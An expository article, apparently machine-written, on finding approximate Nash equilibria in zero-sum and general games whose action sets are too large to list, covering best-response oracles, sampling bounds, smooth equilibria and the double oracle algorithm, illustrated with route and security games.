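# Computing approximate Nash equilibria with best-response oracles when the actions are too many to list

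## Games whose actions are too many to list

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player from which no player gains by switching alone. For two players with opposed interests and a few hundred options each, finding one is routine, using a table of the payoffs for every pair of options and a standard optimisation program. In many games of practical interest, the table is too large to write down. One option may be a patrol route through a city, the order in which a team searches a building, or a complete plan for playing a hand of poker, and the number of options grows exponentially with the size of the map or the length of the game. Algorithms for these games work without the table. They use a subroutine that finds the best single option against a given opponent, or they draw options at random, and they build an approximate equilibrium from the few options they find.

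### A game of routes

An attacker wants to cross a network of one-way roads with a single entrance, and a defender wants to intercept the attacker. Every junction forks into an upper and a lower road, and roads from neighbouring junctions meet again, so going up and then down leads to the same place as going down and then up. Each player chooses a complete route in advance and learns nothing about the other on the way. For each road e that both travel, the attacker pays the defender a fixed amount w(e), such as the value of the cargo that a patrol seizes there.

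An *action* (called a "pure strategy" in much of the literature) is one complete choice open to a player, here a whole route. A route through k junctions involves k two-way decisions, so each player has N = 2ᵏ actions. For k = 40, that is about 1.1 × 10¹² routes, although the map has only 820 junctions and 1,640 roads.

In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) study a general family of such games, in which each player picks a path through a network arranged in layers, and use it to model pursuit, attacks on supply lines and poaching. Even small maps can have too many actions to list. After the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, the city's police began to schedule road checkpoints. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) modelled this as a game in which the police place checkpoints and an attacker picks a route.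 On a map of 20 intersections with a road between every two, police with five checkpoints have about 2 billion placements and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. The paper's simplified map of southern Mumbai has more than 250 intersections.

### Equilibrium with two roads

The definitions are easiest to see at k = 1, where each player chooses between one upper and one lower road. Let the upper road have weight 3 and the lower road weight 1. The *payoff matrix* A lists what the attacker pays the defender for each pair of actions:

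| | Attacker goes up | Attacker goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Defender goes up | 3 | 0 |
| Defender goes down | 0 | 1 |

The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player gains the other loses, and so a single matrix describes it completely. Neither player can afford to be predictable. If the defender always goes up, the attacker goes down and pays nothing. A player therefore needs a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over actions, and the *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of actions that it plays with positive probability. Write x for the defender's mixed strategy and y for the attacker's. The average payment is

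xᵀAy = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

Row i gives the defender an expected payoff of (Ay)ᵢ against y, and column j gives the attacker an expected loss of (xᵀA)ⱼ against x. Since xᵀAy is a weighted average of the numbers (Ay)ᵢ, no mixture can do better than the best single row. So a player who knows the opponent's mixed strategy always has a *best response* that is a single action, and an algorithm that looks for profitable deviations only has to check single actions.

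Algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so the field needs a measure of how far off they are. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium* no player can gain more than ε by switching alone:

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵀAy ≤ minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ + ε.

*Exploitability* adds up what the two players could gain. The defender's possible gain is maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy and the attacker's is xᵀAy − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ, so the middle term cancels:

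exploitability(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ.

Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players toss a fair coin. The average payment is (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1. The defender could earn 1.5 by always going up, a gain of 0.5, and the attacker could pay only 0.5 by always going down, also a gain of 0.5. The coin tosses therefore form a 0.5-Nash equilibrium, and their exploitability is the sum of the gains, 1. Now let each player go up with probability 1/4. Both rows earn 3/4 and both columns cost 3/4, so neither player can gain by switching. Both players use the expensive road less, which makes sense for the defender because the attacker is avoiding it.

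The two measures differ by at most a factor of two. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that an ε-Nash equilibrium has exploitability at most 2ε (the coin tosses reach that limit), and that exploitability below ε guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium. Papers define exploitability differently, which matters when comparing published numbers. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, define it as the sum used here, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses the average of the two gains, which is half that sum.

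### The linear program and where it breaks

A cautious defender would choose x to make the worst column as good as possible. That is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear:

maximise u subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ u for every column j, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

In the two-road game the constraints read 3x₁ ≥ u and x₂ ≥ u, and the best solution is x = (1/4, 3/4) with u = 3/4. The attacker's problem is the mirror image: minimise v subject to Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ v for every row i, where y is a probability distribution. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the two optimal values always coincide:

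maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy.

The common number is the *value* of the game. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives the short modern proof of the minimax theorem. The two linear programs are duals of each other and both are feasible, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. When George Dantzig explained linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality, which he had guessed was the minimax theorem in another form.

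A player therefore loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance. Exploitability also splits into one part for each player, measured from the value v. The attacker's part is maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v, and the defender's is v − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ. With the coin tosses these are 0.75 and 0.25, so the attacker's coin toss is the worse mistake, although each player could gain 0.5 by switching.

A game whose matrix fits in memory can therefore be solved in polynomial time, but the route game's matrix quickly becomes too large to store. At k = 40 it has 2⁸⁰ entries, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and at least half of them are nonzero because half of all pairs of routes share their first road. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables and 40.8 billion nonzero coefficients on 76 graphics processors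 in about half an hour. To their knowledge, it is the largest separately checked solution of a linear program on graphics processors. The route game at k = 40 has more than ten trillion times as many nonzero coefficients, and even at k = 18 its matrix has more entries than that program has nonzero coefficients. Faster solvers that avoid the linear program do not help much, since the usual ones still multiply the whole matrix by a vector at every step. At k = 40, even one mixed strategy, stored as a full vector of 2⁴⁰ double-precision numbers, takes almost 9 terabytes.

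### Two subroutines in place of the matrix

An algorithm can work with a matrix that nobody has written down if it can request facts about the matrix. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, formalise two oracles that answer such requests. A *value oracle* takes one action of each player and returns the single entry Aᵢⱼ. A *best-response oracle* takes the opponent's mixed strategy, written as a list of the actions in its support with their probabilities, and returns an action that does best against it. In the route game, the value oracle only has to add up the weights of the roads that the two routes share. A value oracle is nearly useless by itself, because one excellent action may be anywhere among the N, and an algorithm that reads one entry at a time finds it only by luck. Hazan and Koren cite as folklore that any algorithm limited to a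 value oracle needs time proportional to N.

The best-response oracle looks much harder to build, since it has to pick the best of 10¹² routes. But the payments in the route game add up road by road, and that changes the problem. Let f(e) be the probability that the defender's route includes road e. An attacker who takes route r expects to pay

Σ w(e) f(e), summed over the roads e on r.

Treat w(e) f(e) as the length of road e, and the attacker's best response is the shortest route through the network.

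The attacker first goes through the defender's list of routes and adds each route's probability to the roads on it, which gives f. The attacker then works backwards from the far side, recording the shorter of the two ways onward at each junction, which takes 820 comparisons for k = 40. The defender has to find the longest route, with lengths computed from the attacker's list. The same backward sweep finds it, because every road points forward and so no route can loop.

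A case with k = 2 and all weights equal to 1 shows why the sweep has to start from the end. Let the defender play up-up with probability 0.52, down-up with 0.24 and down-down with 0.24. The defender is less likely to take the lower first road than the upper one (0.48 against 0.52), but either continuation from the lower road adds 0.24, so an attacker who takes it has an expected loss of 0.72. Up-down has an expected loss of only 0.52, because the defender never goes down after going up.

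Other enormous action sets have equally simple oracles. In *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017) describe a searcher who opens boxes one at a time, at a known cost per box, until a hidden object turns up. Twenty boxes can be searched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The best response to a known hiding strategy is to sort the boxes by the probability that they hold the object divided by their cost, and open the highest first. If the hider conceals two objects, nobody knew when the paper was written whether an efficient method for finding the best order exists.

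When payments in the route game are additive, not only is the oracle quick, but an equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time. The expected payment depends only on how often each player uses each road, and Černý and colleagues show that a linear program over those frequencies finds an equilibrium. The program's size grows with the map, not with the number of routes. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* contains a similar result for a drug smuggler's path against a single inspection point. The additive route game is therefore a convenient illustration, but not a hard problem.

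Suppose instead that the patrol arrests the attacker at their first meeting, so being caught counts only once. Road frequencies then no longer determine the payoff. In a small example from Černý and colleagues, the attacker has to coordinate the choice at a later fork with the choice at an earlier one, because getting past the first road undetected is evidence about where the defender went. Even computing a best response is NP-hard in this version, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In the Mumbai checkpoint game, the best-response problem is NP-hard for both players. In such cases, researchers write the oracle as an integer program and use commercial solvers, which can often solve it.

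### Counting the cost

The running time of an oracle method depends mainly on the number of oracle calls and the work per call. In the additive route game, a call against a list of a thousand routes takes about 40,000 additions to find the road frequencies and 820 comparisons for the sweep. A thousand such calls take about forty million elementary steps, a fraction of a second on a laptop. If the method needed close to N calls, it would still be too slow.

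Theoretical work tends to focus on the number of oracle calls, and practical work on the time each call takes. Hazan and Koren count each call as one unit of time, however hard the underlying problem, because they want to know how many calls and other steps are unavoidable. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, planned paths for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors. Their oracle was a standard shortest-path routine, and calls to it took 90% or more of the running time, while solving the small games between calls took almost none.

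Methods can also trade time per iteration against the number of iterations. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the time per iteration, the best-response calls per iteration and the number of iterations for games that may have infinitely many actions. Earlier methods for such games used a more powerful oracle and needed few iterations, but a single iteration could take exponentially long. The paper's method has fast iterations but needs exponentially many of them in the worst case.

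Each oracle call also takes more work as the opponent's list grows. In the route game, each listed route requires forty more additions. In the integer programs of Černý and colleagues, each listed route adds a variable and a constraint, and they expect long lists to make the programs hard to solve.

A mixed strategy that gave a probability for every action would also be too long to write out. An oracle method instead returns a short list of actions with their probabilities, and every unlisted action has probability zero. A thousand routes of 40 up-or-down choices, each with its probability, fit in about 13 kilobytes. Anyone with the two best-response oracles can check a returned pair of strategies x and y without trusting the method that produced it. One call for each player gives maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ and minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ, and the difference is the exploitability in the full game, including unlisted routes.

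Nothing so far guarantees that a good short list of actions exists. An equilibrium might need to spread its probability over billions of routes, and then no oracle would help, however fast. Černý and colleagues found that equilibria on street maps used a tiny fraction of the available paths, but results from a handful of maps don't prove that this holds in general. Even where a short list does exist, some procedure has to pick its members out of 10¹² candidates.

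## Proofs that a few actions suffice, and what random sampling can find

Some games force both players to use every action they have. Suppose one player hides a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it, earning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With k = 1 this is matching pennies with the payoffs rescaled. Each player has N = 2ᵏ actions. If the hider uses some string with probability above 1/N, the guesser can name that string every time, and if the guesser names some string with probability below 1/N, the hider can choose that string every time. So in the only equilibrium both players choose uniformly among all N strings, which for k = 100 are too many to list. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, leaves it as an exercise to build arbitrarily large games of this kind.

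The same game has approximate equilibria that use very few strings. Suppose the hider picks any ten strings and plays each with probability 1/10. The guesser then wins at most one time in ten. The guesser can always name the same string, because even the best guessing strategy can guarantee a win only 1/N of the time. The exploitability of this pair is 0.1, whether k is 10 or 10,000.

### Short lists in zero-sum games

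The guessing game is an unusually easy case, but every zero-sum game has approximate equilibria that use few actions. Ingo Althöfer proved this in 1994, and Lipton and Young proved it independently in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, let v be the value of the game, and let N be the number of the defender's actions. For any ε > 0 and any whole number s above ln N/(2ε²), the attacker has a list of s actions, possibly with repeats, such that no defender action earns as much as v + ε when the attacker picks uniformly from the list. The defender has a list of the same kind. The bound on the length of a player's list depends on ε and the number of the opponent's actions, but not on the number of the player's own.

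The proof takes a few lines. Start with the attacker's optimal mixed strategy y* and draw s actions from it independently. Fix one defender action i. Each drawn action j costs the attacker Aᵢⱼ against i, a number between 0 and 1, and the expected cost of a draw is at most v because y* is optimal. Over many draws the average cost should therefore end up near v or below it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, limits the probability that the average reaches v + ε to at most

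e^(−2sε²).

When s is above ln N/(2ε²), this probability is less than 1/N. The defender has N actions, so the expected number that reach v + ε is less than 1. The actual number is always a whole number, so it must be 0 for some draw of s actions, and that draw is the list.

For N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, ln N is about 69.3, and 3,466 draws are enough. At 100 bits per action, the list takes about 43 kilobytes. Squaring the number of actions to 2²⁰⁰ doubles the number of draws, while halving ε quadruples it. If both players use such lists, each player's part of the exploitability is below ε and the total is below 2ε. Guaranteeing a 0.1-Nash equilibrium therefore requires ε = 0.05 for each player, or 13,863 draws each.

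Because the payoffs are scaled, a small ε can mean a large error in the original units. In the route game with k = 40 and all weights equal to 1, payments range from 0 to 40, so ε = 0.1 means an error of four roads. The formula gives 1,387 routes for that error. To come within half a road of the value, it gives 88,723 routes, which is still fewer than one in ten million of those on the map.

In general the list must grow with log N. Consider a game with 40 items in which the attacker picks one, the defender picks any 20, and the defender earns 1 if the attacker's item is among them and 0 otherwise. The defender has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ actions and the value is 1/2. An attacker who uses 20 items or fewer loses every time, since the defender can choose a set that contains them all. Holding the defender to 0.6 takes at least 34 items, because the 20 likeliest of 33 items carry at least 20/33 of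 the probability, which is more than 0.6. If there are more items and the defender still picks half of them, the number of defender actions grows almost as fast as 2 to the number of items, and the attacker still needs more than half of the items to avoid losing every time. Babichenko and Peretz (2018) note in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* that Althöfer had shown that the order log N cannot be improved.

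### Any two-player game

Outside zero-sum games, each player has a separate payoff matrix and there is no single value to measure against. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, showed that sampling still works. Their result applies to any Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) of a two-player game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose we draw s ≥ 12 ln N/ε² actions from x* and s from y*. With positive probability, the uniform mixtures x′ and y′ over these draws form an ε-Nash equilibrium and give each player a payoff within ε of their payoff at (x*, y*).

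Both strategies change at once here, so the proof has to control the players' own payoffs as well as their temptations. Suppose that the row player's payoff moves by less than ε/2 when (x′, y′) replaces (x*, y*). Suppose also that no action i gains ε/2 or more when y′ replaces y*. Then for every action i,

payoff of i against y′ < payoff of i against y* + ε/2 ≤ payoff of x* against y* + ε/2 < payoff of x′ against y′ + ε.

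The middle step holds because x* is a best response to y*. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each possible failure, and Lipton and colleagues add them up over both players and all N deviations to get

8e^(−sε²/8) + 2N(e^(−sε²/2) + 4e^(−sε²/8)).

With s = 12 ln N/ε², this sum is below 1 for every N from 66 upwards, so some draw succeeds.

For N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is 83,178 draws per player. The sum is then below 10⁻¹⁴, so nearly every sample of that size would work, and the constant 12 is larger than it needs to be. The sum counts the shift in a player's own payoff N times, once per deviation, although it is a single event. Counting it once leaves 8e^(−sε²/8) + 2Ne^(−sε²/2), which drops below 1 at about 14,000 draws, almost the same as in the zero-sum case.

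More players make the lists longer, though less than one might expect. For ten players with 2¹⁰⁰ actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound of Lipton and colleagues is about 2.2 million draws per player, because it grows with the square of the number of players. Babichenko and Peretz's bound is about 61,000. With several opponents, the combinations of their draws are not independent, because different combinations can share a draw. Babichenko and Peretz sort the combinations into groups in which no draw appears twice, and apply Hoeffding's inequality within each group.

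Lipton and colleagues also show that the lists can be shorter if the players only want to reproduce the payoffs of an equilibrium. In that case 5/ε² draws each are enough, which is 500 for ε = 0.1 and any N. The resulting strategies are not an equilibrium, and a player may gain a lot by playing an action outside the list, so Lipton and colleagues imagine the players signing a treaty to stay on it.

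The other result is that if one player's payoff matrix has rank r, meaning that only r of its rows are linearly independent, then the game has an exact equilibrium in which the other player uses at most r + 1 actions. In the additive route game, the matrix is a sum of 1,640 rank-1 matrices, one for each road. So although each player has 10¹² routes, the game has an exact equilibrium with at most 1,641 routes per player. The guessing game's matrix has rank N, so the result gives no useful bound.

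### The missing equilibrium

The sampling proofs all draw actions from an equilibrium strategy. Anyone who could do that would already have solved the game, so the theorems prove that a short list exists without showing how to find one. A program can try every short list, which is infeasible for N = 2¹⁰⁰, or it can learn weights on the actions and draw from those, which requires extra structure in the game. Best-response oracles do not remove the difficulty in general. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites Hazan and Koren's result that no oracle algorithm always succeeds in a number of rounds logarithmic in N.

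### Solving a random piece of the game

Without an equilibrium to sample from, the obvious approach is to draw actions from a known distribution, such as the uniform distribution over routes, and solve the small game that results. In *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games*, Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues worked out what this guarantees. Borri, Bopardikar and colleagues (2011), in *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing*, call the method the sampled saddle-point algorithm ("saddle point" is another name for an equilibrium of a zero-sum game). For the attacker, it works as follows.

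1. Draw m of the attacker's own actions and n of the defender's, all independently.
2. Look up the payoffs of the m × n pairs with the value oracle.
3. Solve this small game by linear programming. The solution is a mixed strategy over the m attacker actions and a *sampled value* V, the most that the attacker would pay on average against any of the n defender actions.
4. Play that mixed strategy in the full game.

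The guarantee concerns a defender who also explores at random. The defender draws at most q actions from the same distribution that the attacker used for the defender's side, and then mixes over them in any way at all. If the attacker takes

n = ⌈(m + 1)/δ − 1⌉ · q,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the attacker pays no more than V on average. The size of the full game does not appear in the formula, and the full game may even be infinite. With m = 50, δ = 0.05 and q = 100, the attacker needs 101,900 defender actions and a table of about 5 million payoffs.

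The bound follows from a symmetry argument that Bopardikar and colleagues take from work on optimisation with randomly drawn constraints. The n defender actions can be divided into 1,019 blocks of 100, each drawn in the same way as the real defender's list. The linear program has 51 unknowns, the 50 probabilities and V, so at most 51 blocks determine its solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. If the real defender's list is added as block number 1,020, it can break the bound only if it is one of the blocks that determine the new solution. All 1,020 blocks are equally likely to be among these, so the probability is at most 51/1,020 = 0.05.

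The probability δ is taken over both the attacker's and the defender's random samples, so an attacker who draws an unlucky sample could get a bad strategy and suffer from it repeatedly. A larger sample guards against this. In the same example, sampling 190,900 defender actions ensures that, except with probability 10⁻⁵, the bound for the resulting strategy holds against at least 95% of defenders. The attacker can also test a finished strategy on new samples. The worst outcome over ⌈1/δ − 1⌉ · q new defender actions, here 1,900, gives a new bound that also fails with probability at most δ. This test needs far fewer samples because their number doesn't depend on m.

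Bopardikar and colleagues tried the method on a game in which one player hides a treasure at one of ten points in a square and the other chooses an order in which to visit them. The searcher has 10! = 3,628,800 routes. Solving a smaller game and then testing the result on fresh draws gave almost as good a bound as solving the full-sized sample. The sample size the formula requires does not depend on N, so in a game of moderate size it can exceed N. Against a searcher who explores up to 1,000 routes, with δ = 0.01 and a 10⁻⁵ chance of an unlucky sample, the hider must sample 3,669,000 routes, more than the game contains. With twenty points, the same settings require about 5.3 million of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes.

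### The rare good action

The guarantee is weak against an opponent who finds actions by some means other than random sampling. Take a game with N = 2¹⁰⁰ actions per player and value 1, in which one defender action earns 1 against everything and all others earn 0. If the attacker draws a trillion defender actions uniformly, the probability that the good one is among them is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the sampled table is almost certainly all zeros, with value 0. If the defender also solves a sampled game, the defender earns 0 and could earn 1 by switching, so the exploitability is 1, the largest possible. The theorem still holds, because a defender who explores at random will almost never find the good action either, and the attacker will lose 0. But a defender with a best-response oracle finds it in one call.

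The route game can have the same structure. Suppose k = 40, the forty roads along the top edge have weight 0, and every other road has weight 1. An attacker who always goes up crosses with total weight 0. A million uniformly random routes include that one with probability about one in a million, and every other route leaves the top edge and never returns to it. The shortest-path routine returns a route of weight 0 whatever list the defender is using.

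Bopardikar and colleagues consider a defender who samples from a different distribution than the attacker. They define a *mismatch factor* μ, roughly the largest ratio of the probability that the defender's distribution breaks a bound to the probability that the attacker's does. The attacker's sample has to grow by the factor μ, which can be extremely large if the defender plays an action that the attacker's distribution almost never produces. However, the original sample size is still enough if the neglected action is never better for the defender than another action, and the attacker samples that other action more often in its place.

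### Guessing before seeing the payoffs

A more extreme version of blind search draws a pair of mixed strategies from a distribution fixed before the game is known, and uses the payoffs only to test whether the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou called such procedures *oblivious* in 2009. The theorems on short lists give a lower bound on the chance of success. At least one pair of lists of length s works, and there are at most N²ˢ pairs, so a pair drawn uniformly at random works with probability at least N⁻²ˢ. Since s is of order log N/ε², this probability is at least 2 to the power −O((log N)²/ε²).

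Ben Daniel (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search*, found the exact leading term in November 2026 for *symmetric constant-sum games*. In these games both players choose from the same N actions and their payoffs always add up to 1, as in rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Let P be the probability that the best possible guessing distribution succeeds on the game that is worst for it. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2,

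−log₂ P = (1 + o(1)) · (log₂ N)² / (4c), with c = 1 − H₂(1/2 + ε).

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the o(1) term tends to 0 as N grows. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.029. With N = 2¹⁰⁰ the leading term is about 86,000, so the best chance of success is roughly one in 2⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰. The smaller terms are not negligible at this size, but they do not change the conclusion.

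A simple procedure attains the exponent. It chooses a length s uniformly between 1 and ⌈(log₂ N + 1)/c⌉, which is 3,477 in the example, draws s actions uniformly, and proposes the uniform mixture over them for both players. Ben Daniel proves that for some length s in this range, at least about 2^(cs²) of the N^s ordered lists succeed. A random list of that length therefore succeeds with probability at least about 2^−(s·log₂ N − cs²), and s·log₂ N − cs² is never larger than (log₂ N)²/(4c).

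No other distribution does better, because in some games the good actions are hard to find. Ben Daniel constructs a game with a secret set of about √N actions that beat all the others, and settles the contests within the set by fair coin flips. A successful proposal has to put most of its probability on secret actions, since otherwise a secret action beats it. It also has to include about (log₂ N)/(2c) of them, since with fewer, some other secret action happens to beat too large a share of them. Guessing each one by chance takes about (log₂ N)/2 bits, so guessing them all takes about (log₂ N)²/(4c) bits. Looking up payoffs before proposing doesn't change the leading term, as long as the number of look-ups grows more slowly than any power of N.

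The exponent is four times larger for a related task in arbitrary zero-sum games, where one player has to propose a *security strategy*. This is a strategy that holds the opponent to within ε of the value, which is known here to be 1/2. The number of bits of luck is then (log₂ N)²/c to leading order, or about 344,000 in the example. In a symmetric game, the secret actions are both the ones to be found and the ones that exploit a proposal with too few names, so the set has to be large, which makes each member easier to hit. In an arbitrary zero-sum game, the opponent's N separate actions exploit such proposals, so the secret set can be tiny. Each name then takes nearly the full log₂ N bits, and a proposal needs about (log₂ N)/c names. Both factors are double those in the symmetric game. Drawing from an optimal strategy, as Althöfer and Lipton and Young do in their proofs, matches this exponent,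 so their argument is the best possible for this task.

For general two-player games, the sharp constant is unknown. When ε is small, Ben Daniel's upper and lower bounds on the exponent differ by a factor of four.

These are worst cases, and blind guessing works well in some games. Babichenko (2018), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, considers games with an equilibrium in which no action has probability above b/N, for some constant b. Among pairs of uniformly drawn lists of length s = (8/ε²)(ln N + ln 2), at least a fraction 1/(2b²ˢ) are ε-Nash equilibria. For fixed b and ε, this bound is one over a power of N, though the exponent can be very large. At b = 1, at least half of the pairs are ε-Nash equilibria. The string-guessing game, whose exact equilibrium needs every action, has b = 1 and is therefore among the easiest games to solve by guessing.

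### Smooth Nash equilibria

If random search fails only because it misses rare good actions, one option is to stop requiring protection against them. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) defines a mixed strategy as *σ-smooth* if it gives no action a probability above 1/(σN), so that it spreads over at least a fraction σ of all N actions. In an ε-approximate *σ-smooth Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by switching to a σ-smooth strategy. This is an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium when σ = 1/N, because every strategy is then smooth, while at σ = 1 only the uniform strategy is smooth and the condition is very weak.

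In the weak version of the definition, the players may use any strategies and only the deviations have to be smooth. For a fixed number of players, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that every game has a weak ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes uniformly over a list of actions whose length is proportional to log(1/σ)/ε² and does not depend on the number of actions in the game.

Log N appeared in the proofs for ordinary equilibria because the sample had to estimate the payoff of every deviation accurately. Smooth deviations don't require this, because they cannot concentrate on a single action whose payoff is overestimated. For example, suppose σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and we draw 7,200 opponent actions from an exact smooth equilibrium. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample overestimates the payoff of any given action by more than 0.025 with probability at most e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012.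 On average, then, at most 0.012% of all actions are overestimated by that much. A 0.01-smooth strategy can give those actions at most 100 times their share of the action set, a total probability of about 0.012. The sample therefore overestimates a smooth deviation's payoff by at most about 0.025 + 0.012 on average, whether N is a million or 2¹⁰⁰. Daskalakis and colleagues use a sharper version of this argument.

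Smoothness also makes it possible to find a good list without knowing the equilibrium in advance. Every game has an exact equilibrium in which the players' own strategies are σ-smooth too, meaning that they play no action more than 1/σ times as often as the uniform distribution does. Among roughly 1/σ uniform draws, one can therefore usually be treated as a draw from the equilibrium, so a uniform sample somewhat larger than 1/σ times the length of the required list will very probably contain a good list. The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues draws such a sample for each player and tries every short list inside it. It tests each candidate by drawing another uniform sample of deviations and averaging the payoffs of the best fraction σ, which estimates the payoff of the best smooth deviation without going through all N actions.

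The number of payoff look-ups is constant once σ, ε, the number of players and the permitted failure probability are fixed, but the constant is large. For two players the bound grows as the cube of 1/(ε²σ). For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, that cube is 10¹² before logarithmic factors, and trying all the short lists takes far longer than the look-ups. The method also cannot find a strong equilibrium, in which the players' own strategies must be smooth, because a strategy that uses only a short list of actions is never smooth in a large game. Daskalakis and colleagues show that finding a strong equilibrium takes a number of look-ups proportional to N, even with a single player.

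A player in a smooth equilibrium can be far from a best response, as the game with one good defender action shows. With σ = 0.01, a deviation can put a probability of at most 100/N on that action. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, a defender who earns 0 when that action would earn 1 is therefore in an almost perfect smooth equilibrium. That may be a fair description of players who can only search at random, but the defender in the route game has a fast best-response oracle and no reason to consider only smooth deviations.

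## Double oracle: growing a small game until it solves the large one

A random sample almost never contains the free route along the top edge, but a shortest-path routine finds it in one call. In 2003, McMahan and colleagues built a complete algorithm from such calls for their game between a robot and hidden sensors. They named it *double oracle* because it uses a best-response oracle for each player. It keeps a short list of actions for each player, solves the small game limited to those actions, and adds each player's best response to that solution to their list.

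### The algorithm and its certificate

In the notation of the route game, where the attacker pays the defender, double oracle works as follows.

1. Put one arbitrary action on each player's list.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which each player may use only listed actions, by linear programming. The solution consists of a mixed strategy x for the defender, a mixed strategy y for the attacker, and the restricted value u.
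3. Call both oracles on the full game. The defender's best response to y earns U = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ. The attacker's best response to x costs L = minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ.
4. If U − L is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return x and y. Otherwise add the two best responses to the lists and go back to step 2.

After a thousand rounds, the restricted game's table has at most about a million entries, whatever N is, and the value oracle fills them in.

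The two numbers from step 3 bracket the value v of the full game:

L ≤ v ≤ U.

A defender who plays x earns at least L on average against every attacker action, including those not on the list, so v is at least L. An attacker who plays y loses at most U on average, so v is at most U. The difference U − L is the exploitability of x and y in the full game. Every round gives this exact measure of the error with no extra computation, since the algorithm needs both best responses anyway.

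Suppose both lists start with only the upper road in the two-road game. The attacker loses 3, and the defender cannot do better against an attacker who always goes up. The attacker would lose nothing by going down, so the bracket is [0, 3]. Adding the lower road to the attacker's list gives the second restricted game, in which the attacker goes down and loses nothing. The defender could then gain 1 by going down too, so the bracket narrows to [0, 1]. The third restricted game is the whole game, and both ends of the bracket equal 3/4.

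### Generating variables and constraints

Double oracle solves a linear program without writing it out in full. The defender's program has one variable for each defender action and one constraint for each attacker action, and the restricted game keeps only a few of each.

Techniques for programs with too many variables are older than double oracle. *Column generation* solves the program with a few variables, then uses the dual solution to find a missing variable that would improve the result. Here the dual solution is the attacker's strategy y. Adding defender action i improves the objective at the rate (Ay)ᵢ − u, so the most promising missing variable is the defender's best response to y. *Constraint generation* solves the program with a few constraints, then finds a missing constraint that the solution violates. The solution violates the constraint for attacker action j by u − (xᵀA)ⱼ, so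 the most violated constraint is the one for the attacker's best response to x.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) explains why a few variables are enough when there are few constraints besides nonnegativity. At an optimal corner of the feasible region, at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables. If most of the constraints only require a probability to be nonnegative, then most of the probabilities must be zero.

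McMahan and colleagues first describe a version with a single oracle, which generates the robot's paths one by one but keeps every sensor placement in the program from the start. This is an instance of a method Benders published in 1962, in which a "master" program gains one constraint for each path found. It works well if the opponent has few actions. With two sensors and 100 possible locations, there are 4,950 placements, and each needs a list of costs covering every grid cell and direction of movement. On the paper's largest grid, 32 of these lists took about 236 megabytes, so 4,950 would take more than 36 gigabytes. Double oracle stores only the placements that the second oracle has returned.

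### Why it stops, and why it is then right

Suppose that in some round both oracles return actions that are already on the lists. Since x and y are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed defender action earns more than u against y, so U = u. Likewise, no listed attacker action gives the defender less than u against x, so L = u. Since U = L, the exploitability is zero, and x and y are an equilibrium of the full game.

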